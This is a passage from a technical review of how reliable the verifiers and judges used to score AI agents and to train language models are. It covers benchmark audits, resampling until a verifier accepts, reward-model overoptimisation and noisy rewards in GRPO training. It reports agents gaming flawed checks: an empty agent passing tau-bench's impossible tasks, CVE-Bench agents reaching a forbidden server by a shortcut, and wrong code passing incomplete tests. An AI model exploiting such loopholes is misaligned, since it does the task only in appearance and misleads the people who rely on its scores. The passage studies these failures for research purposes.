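The paper's abstract reports that under 8% of papers made a comparison, but that is out of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge to check. The counts are approximate, since people who reread 90 of the papers agreed with the model 88.9% of the time about whether there was a comparison. A comparison could also be a single correlation, so the share of papers that report an FPR and an FNR is probably much smaller than 37%. Yang and colleagues also left out tasks whose outputs a program can check, which excludes most work on coding.

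There is less evidence on agents. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Caban chose the papers by hand to cover particular topics, including studies of grader validity and known failures, so 26 in 55 isn't an estimate of the rate across the field.

Papers also tend to leave out which version of a verifier they used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. A single auditor gave eight agent benchmarks an average of 0.38 and four older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks an average of 0.66. The scoring scheme includes the grader's version but not how often the grader is wrong.

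In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi note that training papers proposing a stronger verifier rarely report its own false positives. TinyV, for example, consults a small model only when a rule-based checker has rejected an answer, so the small model can only add acceptances, and every mistake it adds is a false positive. Users would want to know TinyV's false positive rate more than any other number, but the paper doesn't report it. All 58 studies concern verifier errors, so papers that merely use a verifier probably report even less, though nobody seems to have measured this.

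Agents' scores don't get much statistical care either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A team that doesn't check its verifier may also be relying on someone else's audit, which works only while the verifier behaves as it did in that audit. The WebVoyager judge, for example, agreed with people far less closely on Fara-7B's runs than it had in the WebVoyager developers' own test.

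### Flaws in benchmarks already in use

If developers routinely audited verifiers, popular benchmarks should contain few errors that a simple test would expose. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers whether solving a task requires the intended ability (task validity), whether a positive verdict means the agent did the task (outcome validity), and how openly developers report limitations. Under the checklist, a benchmark with a model judge should provide evidence of the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people.

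Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. All ten had flaws in reporting, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. WebArena, a set of web tasks, used an unvalidated model judge that accepted an empty reply on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A".

The clearest case is tau-bench, which tests customer service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse, so the verifier passes any run on these tasks that leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses also changes nothing, so it scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

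If a run counts as failed when the customer gets no reply, an agent that returns only empty responses never succeeds. Its score is therefore the verifier's false positive rate on empty responses, which anyone could have measured without human labels.

In a much larger audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for flaws in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in a further 15.1%. These percentages include unclear instructions and missing software as well as wrong answer keys and bad tests, so they aren't verifier error rates. Problems with the evaluation itself made up 51% of the issues in safety benchmarks and 57% in retrieval benchmarks.

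The auditor also needed checking, so Wang and colleagues compared its findings with issues that other people had identified and reviewed a sample by hand. The table counts only strict matches, and the auditor in the first three rows ran on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Compared with | Known issues the auditor found | Auditor's findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 of 21 | 58% |
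| Curated issues in BixBench | 15 of 24 | 50% |
| Curated issues in ScienceAgentBench | 10 of 12 | 41% |
| Manual review of 56 major issues | – | 73% |

The maintainers' fixes are the most convincing reference because the maintainers made them without seeing the audit. Their list wasn't exhaustive, so a finding missing from it could still be real. The manual review confirmed 73% of findings, or 91% if partly correct ones count. If the 73% held for every benchmark, around 19% of the tasks would have a major issue, plus any the auditor missed. That estimate is rough because the 56 issues came from only 12 benchmarks.

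Both audits show that earlier checks missed many flaws, but not that nobody checked. They also don't explain why the flaws persisted.

### Labels are expensive

Running an agent on another thousand tasks takes computer time, but auditing its verifier takes people's time. Sun and colleagues needed 47 minutes per label for OSReward. At that rate, 200 labels would take one person about 157 hours, or a month of work. Researchers try to avoid this work. For example, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) evaluates 21 model judges on about 541,000 judgments, but the only human labels it uses came with existing benchmarks.

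Cost is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues found 425 papers that didn't compare their judge with people, 179 of which had already collected human ratings. In about 137 of those, nearly a third of the 425, people and the judge rated at least one of the same qualities. Some may have had people rate different outputs, so a comparison would have needed new labels, but the rest could have calculated it from the ratings they already had.

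Cost also doesn't explain why so few developers use tests that need no labels, such as running an empty agent. The checking programs that Shi and colleagues generated had all given the reference answer full marks, but that test can reveal only false negatives. Changing the key number in a finished document was almost as easy and revealed the false positives.

### A false positive looks like progress

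When a change to an agent lowers its score, developers ask why straight away. They are less likely to question a rise, because they were hoping for one, and they can't tell from the score whether some of the rise comes from false positives.

The errors that survive in published benchmarks fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues measured six distortions in existing benchmarks, five of which made agents look better. KernelBench's tests, for example, varied the numbers given to graphics-card code but not the shape of the data, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct code by about 31 points. The exception was OSWorld, where changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points. Zhu and colleagues were looking for shortcuts, though, so they may have been more likely to find errors that inflate scores.

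Too much success can also look suspicious. Researchers revising CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites, noticed that agents kept passing one kind of attack. The agents were supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it directly over the same internal network. Blocking this reduced success rates by 10%. The explanation therefore works best for believable improvements, such as a rise from 40% to 49%, which usually don't prompt a check the way a score of 100% does.

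### People read the failures first

Developers read failed runs to learn how to improve the agent. When they find runs that should have passed, they fix the verifier. They have less reason to read passed runs, so they are less likely to notice the verifier's false positives.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and its verifier has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%. The agent's score is then 45%, or 5 points too low. If developers repair every false negative but leave the false positives, each repair is correct and the verifier's accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, but the score becomes 55%, or 5 points too high.

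Several audits have this emphasis on failure. OpenAI drew its SWE-bench Verified sample from problems that models often failed, and Xu and colleagues examined only answers that a checker had rejected. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scheme gives credit for a breakdown of why agents failed, but not for one of how they passed. Wang and colleagues define a major issue as one that makes a task unsolvable, which fits overly strict tests better than overly lenient ones. Unsurprisingly, then, average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 rose by almost 10% when the team removed the tasks with issues.

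Low scores do lead people to faults in a verifier. At Scale AI, a judge scored a financial memo at only 0.5, although the memo was known to be perfect. Shi and colleagues discovered that the judge couldn't see the memo's charts, and once they fixed this, the memo scored 0.98. The repaired judge also caught another model's chart that showed a loss as a gain, so investigating a false negative can remove false positives too.

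Some developers check only the positives. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a tool that flags particular behaviours in agents' transcripts. Its developers reviewed at least 30 flagged runs for each of three benchmarks and reported only precision, because in long transcripts it is "much easier to validate false positives than false negatives". Teams that plan to train on accepted runs also tend to read those. Perhaps people check the verdicts they are about to act on, which are the failures for someone improving an agent's score. This is a guess from a few examples, since nobody seems to have recorded which runs developers read.

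### A "verifiable" reward sounds exact

The word "verifiable" in RLVR may discourage checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a paper on the training method PRIME that calls exact matching unhackable. They also cite a survey that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers. In one set of tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, their precision was at least 99%. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, is also very reliable at deciding whether a proof establishes a given statement. But somebody has to write the statement, and it may not express the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks that use such proofs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were proven mechanically. The findings included statements that were trivially true and others that couldn't be proved.

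Caban gives a related reason why nobody can currently quantify the validity of scoring on several agent benchmarks. Three of the four he examined score with a fixed rule, so there is no second rater and agreement between raters is undefined. That is right about agreement, but it doesn't prevent an audit. People can label a sample of runs and count how often the rule is wrong. (A rule that accepted everything would also be perfectly consistent.)

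It is unclear how much this belief matters in practice. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, but developers may know that it makes errors and use it anyway because it takes little compute and is repeatable.

### A shared verifier has no clear owner

Hundreds of teams may use a benchmark that a few researchers wrote for one paper. Those researchers may have moved on to other work, and each team can reasonably assume that the researchers checked the verifier.

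Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, nominally for the same model, about ten points apart. The reports used different software around the model, and the official version of that software had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. OSWorld's broken browser tasks are a more direct example, because their checks needed maintenance whenever a website changed its layout.

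Sharing a verifier also brings more people who might notice its faults. Outsiders have repeatedly audited SWE-bench Verified. A company's private verifier has an obvious owner but no outside users to complain. Scale AI says it runs a defective document through a programmed check before release to confirm that the check catches the defect. No study shows whether owners generally run such tests more often than users of shared benchmarks do.

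### Who checks the checkers?

An audit of a verifier needs human labels for only a sample of runs, and those labels only have to be more reliable than the verifier. People make mistakes when they label runs, but because the labels don't have to be perfect, the audit doesn't require an endless series of further checks.

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 30% of its runs, and its verifier has an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 20%. Annotators labelling a random sample get 5% of successes and 5% of failures wrong. A more careful panel gets 1% of each wrong.

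| Who decides | Expected success rate | Distance from the true 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 42.5% | 12.5 points |
| Annotators | 32.0% | 2.0 points |
| Careful panel | 30.4% | 0.4 points |

Each round of checking removes less error than the one before. With 200 labelled runs, chance could move the annotators' result by about 6 points in either direction, so correcting their 2-point error would hardly matter. The auditor can stop when the remaining error is too small to change the decision that depends on the score.

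This assumes that the auditor has reason to trust the annotators more than the verifier. More labels of the same kind don't provide that reason, since people and models can make the same mistakes. Evidence that the verifier lacked, such as a phone call to the restaurant, is a better basis for trust. Sometimes the auditor knows the correct verdict in advance, as with the empty agent or a document whose key number the auditor has changed. In those cases the regress doesn't start, because the auditor doesn't have to rely on another judge.

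An auditor that makes many mistakes can still be useful for finding errors. More than a quarter of the major issues in the manual review by Wang and colleagues failed the strict test, but each finding pointed to the files it was based on. Checking such a finding is presumably much quicker than examining the whole task.

### Verifiers that researchers do check

AgentRewardBench, VerifyBench, RubricEval and CUAVerifierBench are benchmarks built to test verifiers, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 model judges with human annotators. These projects show that verifiers can have their own test sets and rankings, as agents do. They don't replace an audit of a project's own verifier, which may use a different prompt or see different outputs.

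A few ordinary benchmarks include such an audit. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which tests systems that write research reports, compares its judges' verdicts with over 300 human annotations. On one criterion, the judge's false positive and false negative rates were both under 10%.

*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow the norms of research integrity, includes an even more thorough check. Two model judges agreed on 96.3% of more than 20,000 responses, a rate many teams would have accepted. The researchers still had three people label 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of wording the request, and compared each judge with the human majority. Agreement was lowest on covert requests, both among the people and between them and the judges, which an overall agreement rate would have hidden.

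Developers also correct benchmarks already in use. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed fixes for 22 of its tasks. Four of the fixes simply changed a task's resources or reference solution, and Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate issues in the other 18 tasks. The maintainers didn't find everything, though. The automated auditor flagged 11 tasks that they had left alone, and Wang and colleagues reviewed 7 of these by hand and confirmed 8 of the auditor's 11 findings.

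## How selection turns small error rates into wrong results

A verifier's error rate describes a single verdict on one output, but developers mostly use verdicts to choose among many outputs. The share of wrong results among the chosen outputs can be far higher than the verifier's false positive rate. The simplest way to choose is to let the agent retry until the verifier accepts an output.

### Resampling until the verifier accepts

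Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a task is correct. The process stops at the first accepted attempt, so the chance that the final answer is correct is the verifier's precision on that task, with p as the base rate:

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 would be better than any of the web-task judges in the audits above. If 10% of the agent's attempts are correct, 67% of the attempts this verifier accepts are correct, but if only 1% are correct, that falls to 15%.

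The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Extra attempts make the agent more likely to get an answer accepted, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct. On the 1% task, the verifier accepts about one attempt in 17, and 85% of accepted attempts are wrong.

The effect on a whole set of tasks depends on how many of them are hard. Imagine 100 tasks, half of which the agent gets right in 50% of attempts and half in 1%. With the same verifier, the expected results are:

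| Attempts allowed per task | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 4 | 73 |
| 10 | 51 | 22 | 27 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 0 |

Going from one attempt to ten more than doubles the correct answers, and many developers would accept the extra errors. The next 90 attempts add 4 correct answers and 23 wrong ones, because nearly all the tasks that still have no accepted answer after ten attempts are hard. The verifier score rises from 27% at one attempt to 73% at ten and 100% at 100, so someone who looked only at that score would keep adding attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), which studies how to divide attempts among problems, avoids this mistake by counting a problem as solved only if its accepted answer is actually correct, and by separately reporting the share of problems that ended with a wrong answer.

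### Weak models and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit on the Python exercises in HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites by other researchers as the reference. They collected at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

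One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution did this but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because their lists contained only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear across models from several companies. For some models, even unlimited resampling would have left accuracy below what GPT-4o achieved in one attempt. The formula predicts that a model with a lower p would have a larger share of errors among its accepted solutions even if every model's wrong solutions passed the tests equally often. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that happens to pass, which may be true but isn't needed to predict the trend.

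They also penalised wrong answers. An accepted solution earned 1 point if it was correct and lost a set number of points if it was wrong, while a task with no accepted solution earned nothing. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even though they deducted nothing for the attempts themselves.

A simple model in the paper explains why the later attempts do harm. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the HumanEval tasks were easy, and 87% of attempts at them were correct. The other 42% were hard, and only 13% of attempts at them were correct. The tests accepted every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures.

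| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy, if all earlier attempts failed the tests | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% |

A rejection is evidence that the task is hard. By the third attempt, the model is more likely to produce a wrong solution that passes than a correct one. If the penalty for a wrong solution equals the reward for a correct one, the developer should stop after two attempts. If the penalty is ten times the reward, even the first attempt loses points on average.

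The best stopping point varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong solutions rose only slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when wrong solutions did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would find few of these exercises hard. The limit would apply to such a model on tasks where it usually fails and the tests are incomplete.

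The experiment also left out false negatives. The researchers removed 43 tasks on which some solutions passed the larger suite but failed the original tests. They consider false negatives less of a problem, because the agent can simply try again. That is right for a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof. With any other verifier, rejecting a correct solution gives the agent another chance to produce a wrong one that passes. This is easier to see when the formula is written as odds:

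odds that the accepted answer is correct = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

Halving the TPR lowers the accuracy of accepted answers as much as doubling the FPR. If the TPR in the first example fell from 0.9 to 0.45, 50% of the accepted answers on the 10% task would be correct instead of 67%.

### What happens at the highest scores

Many verifiers give a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off for acceptance. Raising the cut-off lowers both the TPR and the FPR. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one against the other for every possible cut-off. Since the odds depend on TPR / FPR, a stricter cut-off improves them only if it removes a larger share of the accepted failures than of the accepted successes.

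Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out what happens if the developer keeps raising the cut-off and lets the agent try as often as necessary. The accuracy of the accepted answers approaches

s × p / (s × p + 1 − p),

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at zero false positives, or roughly the ratio of TPR to FPR at the very highest scores. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy reaches 100%. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers leads to the same limit as n grows, although resampling gets there with fewer attempts if the curve has the usual concave shape.

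This is a demanding standard on hard tasks. For 90% of the accepted answers to be correct when p is 1%, the TPR has to be about 900 times the FPR, compared with 18 times in the example above.

Results with a few samples say little about that region of the curve. Choosing the better of two answers instead of taking one raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2A − 1),

where A is the chance that the verifier scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A averages over the whole curve, whereas the best of several thousand answers depends almost entirely on the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues proved that the same early results can come from a verifier whose accuracy eventually approaches 100% or from one whose accuracy falls to zero.

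Accuracy can fall only if the ROC curve isn't concave, which means that somewhere on the scale, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct. A rare fault that gets full marks would have this effect. If 1% of outputs contain such a fault and nothing else scores as high, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs will have the fault 63% of the time. An auditor who labelled 100 random outputs would see it about once on average.

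To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each of a few mathematics problems and had open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families score them. The accuracies they calculated from the ROC curves closely matched the simulated ones. They used the same answers for the curves and the simulations, so the match is better evidence that the algebra is right than that the theory predicts results on new answers. On one problem, several verifiers performed almost identically with up to three samples and then diverged. The same thing happened with two verifiers of different sizes on the full test set of GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems.

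### A fault that survives every round

In all these cases the agent stays the same and only the choice among its outputs changes. Training and automated search also make the accepted kinds of output more common before submitting the next batch to the verifier. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an agent initially produces three types of output.

| Type of output | Share at the start | Chance that the verifier accepts it |
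|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 30% | 90% |
| Ordinary failures | 69% | 5% |
| Failures with one particular fault | 1% | 100% |

The TPR is 90% and the FPR is (0.69 × 0.05 + 0.01) / 0.70 = 6.4%, so Youden's J is 0.84 and the verifier looks excellent. Each round of selection multiplies the share of each type by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

| Rounds completed | Correct work (true score) | Ordinary failures | Outputs with the fault | Verifier score | False share of accepted outputs |
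|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 31% | 14% |
| 2 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 90% | 4% |
| 10 | 91% | 0% | 9% | 91% | 10% |
| 20 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 92% | 23% |
| 50 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 99% | 88% |

The verifier score rises throughout. The true score peaks at about 96% after three rounds and then falls to 13%.

After two rounds, only 4% of the accepted outputs are wrong, down from 14%, because most of the failures were ordinary ones, which the verifier is good at removing. But the fault now accounts for almost all of the false positives, compared with less than a quarter at the start. The FPR has risen from 6% to 86%, although the verifier hasn't changed, because the failures it could detect are nearly gone. An auditor who reads only accepted outputs would see the improvement but miss the rise in FPR. An auditor who labels 200 random outputs would find about nine failures, roughly eight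 of which the verifier had accepted.

Once the ordinary failures have gone, the faulty share grows only because the verifier sometimes rejects correct work. Each round, it rejects a tenth of the correct outputs and none of the faulty ones, so the ratio of faulty to correct outputs grows by a factor of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11. From a starting ratio of 1 to 30, faulty outputs become as common as correct ones after about 32 rounds. If the verifier accepted all correct work, the ratio would stay at 1 to 30, and about 3% of outputs would be faulty. With a TPR of 0.7, close to that of the strict web-task verifier audited earlier, faulty outputs would become as common as correct ones in about ten rounds. Making a verifier stricter can therefore speed up the growth of any fault that it still misses.

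The result also depends on which correct work the verifier rejects. The example assumes that it rejects a random tenth each round. Suppose instead that nine-tenths of the correct outputs are of a recognisable kind that always passes, such as bookings with the special request typed exactly as expected, and that the rest always fail. The TPR is still 90% and J is still 0.84, but after one round all the remaining correct work passes and the fault's share of the outputs stops growing. Two verifiers with identical error rates can therefore produce opposite results after fifty rounds, and an ordinary audit wouldn't reveal the difference between them.

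The example also assumes that the agent learns types of output rather than particular outputs. If the same output always gets the same verdict and the agent only learns to repeat accepted outputs, the first round removes everything the verifier rejects and the false share stays at 14% in later rounds. Dorner and colleagues proved a related result for reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward. As the penalty for moving away from the starting policy shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches one that produces only the starting policy's accepted outputs, in their original proportions. Actual training may not find that policy, so neither 14% nor 88% is a forecast. The training experiments in the next two sections are better evidence of what happens in practice.

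### Graded scores

A reward model is a verifier that gives each output a number instead of a verdict. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses. The classic study of optimising against such a score is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the training data for smaller reward models. They then optimised responses from GPT-3 models against a smaller model's score and recorded the large model's score as the true reward.

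They measured how far optimisation had moved the outputs from the starting policy as

d = √KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under the new policy than under the old one, and averages this over the new policy's outputs. For choosing the best of n responses, KL is log n − (n − 1) / n, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000 and 3.2 when n is 60,000. With the true reward set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted best were

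best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d).

α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β the damage from too much of it. Both can depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

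Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the fall in true reward. If a score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting high scores improves the true reward by less than the score, but never lowers it. With equal variances, half of each increase in the score is real. The true reward did fall in the experiments, so either the noise must not have fit these assumptions or the reward models must have had systematic errors. Similarly, the true score in the three-type example would have climbed towards 100% without the fault.

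A common defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

How far it is worth optimising depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that, if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting policy is at most

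σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}).

K is the largest KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the brackets arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2qM are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so no policy can do better than pick the best of those 2qM, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Once K is well above log(qM), the data can't support any further gain.

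This makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and smaller reward models trained on its choices. For each amount of data, they found the highest true reward from choosing among up to 8,192 responses. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in that peak with noise-free labels and 95 to 96% with noisy ones. Plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The theorem limits the reward achievable even with the best possible use of the data, but it doesn't describe a decline. The experiments didn't use human preferences or train a policy against the scores.

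### Errors across the steps of one task

People also use "compounding" to describe errors that accumulate within a single task. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of containing an undetected mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs one. It involves no optimisation, and the agent is no worse on its next task.

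Verifiers contribute to this problem when they judge unfinished work, because their judgements decide how the agent continues. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied a search in which a model writes several versions of the next step. The search keeps the partial solutions that a verifier rates most promising and permanently discards the rest. They compared this with simply having the model write many complete solutions, and counted a problem as solved if any final solution was correct.

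With one final solution each, search guided by a verifier of individual steps was more than 20 points better than the simpler method on GSM8K. With 16 solutions each it was behind, and with 32 it was about 5 points worse. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the gap at 32 was nearly 30 points. A similar search guided by estimates of eventual success also fell behind. In 77 to 89% of its failures, the verifier had at some step dropped every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. These errors are false negatives, and they can occur at every step. The comparison overstates the simpler method's advantage, though, because someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32.

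Small errors in judging partial work can also distort the output without making any of it wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is correct. The verifier rejects every string with a c, but it overrates partial strings that end in a by a small factor, 1 + ε. Every string the program writes is therefore correct, but the strings contain too many a's. The distance from the correct mix of strings, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, grows as ε√H, where H is the string length, until it approaches 1. It grows with length because the surplus of a's increases in proportion to H, while the ordinary variation in their number increases only as √H. With ε at 10%, the distance is about 0.08 for 20 letters, 0.37 for 400 and 0.98 for 10,000.

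A method by Rohatgi and colleagues can avoid this growth because it can erase the last step as well as add a new one. Overrating a partial output makes the method more likely to move to it, but also more likely to back out of it, and the two effects cancel. If an exact check of the finished output is available, the results converge to the correct mix even when the scores for partial outputs are off by a constant factor.

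The guarantee makes long outputs slow to produce, since the time needed grows with the square or cube of their length. The experiments were also small. In one, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, and an error measure for the spread of their lengths was 70, compared with 92 for the method that can't go back. The agent must also be able to undo its steps, which is easy with text but often impossible once it has sent an email or made a payment.

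## Training against random verifier errors

In the fifty-round example above, the true score collapsed because the verifier always accepted one fault. Random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the output is correct, give the agent no such fault to learn. If all verifier errors were random, developers could train on a quite inaccurate verifier and would mostly need more training. The mathematics and several experiments support this.

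### Why comparison within a group helps

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each attempt by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Let r be the true reward, 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The formula for a verifier's observed pass rate also gives the average reward of a single output:

expected reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r.

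The expected group mean follows the same formula, with the group's true success rate in place of r. Subtracting it removes the FPR that stands alone at the front, which leaves

expected (reward − group mean) = J × (r − true success rate),

because 1 − FPR − FNR is Youden's J. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, J is 0.5. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. A perfect verifier would put them 0.75 above the group mean. This one gives them 0.7 on average, against a group mean of 0.325, so they come out 0.375 above it. The signal is half as strong, but it still favours the correct attempts.

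The division by the standard deviation adds a second factor. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, showed that random errors multiply the average update to the model by

J × (standard deviation of true rewards / standard deviation of the verifier's rewards).

The same verifier slows learning more on hard tasks, where fewer attempts are correct. If half of the attempts are correct, the errors barely change the standard deviation and the factor is 0.50. If only 10% are correct, the errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.43 and the factor falls to 0.35.

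When the signal is half as strong, twice as many updates can make up for it on average. But the random variation between updates doesn't shrink with the signal, so averaging over enough attempts to restore the usual ratio of signal to noise would take about four times as many.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked where this process ends. Let p be the share of attempts at a task that fail. In the simplest version of their model,

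rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, failures shrink towards nothing. At zero there is no systematic change, and the policy only drifts by chance. Below zero, failures take over. Any verifier with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one, only more slowly.

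Even a very poor verifier can meet this condition. The worst of the web-task judges audited earlier had a J of 0.28, and only 22% of the runs it accepted had succeeded, yet an agent could learn from it if its errors were random. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a positive J. When an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate but has a J of zero, so the agent learns nothing from it.

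The result is a mean-field one, which means that it replaces the chance results of small groups with their averages. It also assumes that:

- the policy sometimes succeeds at the task,
- each update is small and uses fresh attempts,
- no penalty holds the policy near its starting point,
- all correct outputs have the same chance of rejection, and all wrong ones the same chance of acceptance.

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts, trained five models at each setting for 1,410 steps, and measured how many of 594 other problems the models solved at the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

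| FPR | FNR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The threshold is where the theory predicts. The claim about final accuracy remains untested, because training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind. At a J of −0.1, the model lost nearly all its accuracy, much faster than the formula predicts. The initial decline should have been several times slower than the gains at a J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, adding false negatives and pushing J down further.

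The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the verifier with only false positives did worse. The σ in the formula explains this better than Rad and colleagues' own explanation, which is based on how fast failures disappear late in training. That part of their theory favours a verifier without false negatives, which is the one that did worse. At 12.8% success, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of attempts, so σ is 0.19. The one with only false positives accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44. Learning should start about 2.3 times faster with the first, and the measured gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points. But the formula is symmetrical, so it predicts that false negatives do more harm when the agent succeeds in most of its attempts. False positives may therefore be worse at equal J only on tasks that the agent usually fails.

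### Experiments that found high tolerance

Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, used PPO (proximal policy optimization) to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. They flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. At 50% flips, where J is zero, the model didn't learn. PPO doesn't depend on comparison within a group, so the tolerance isn't limited to GRPO.

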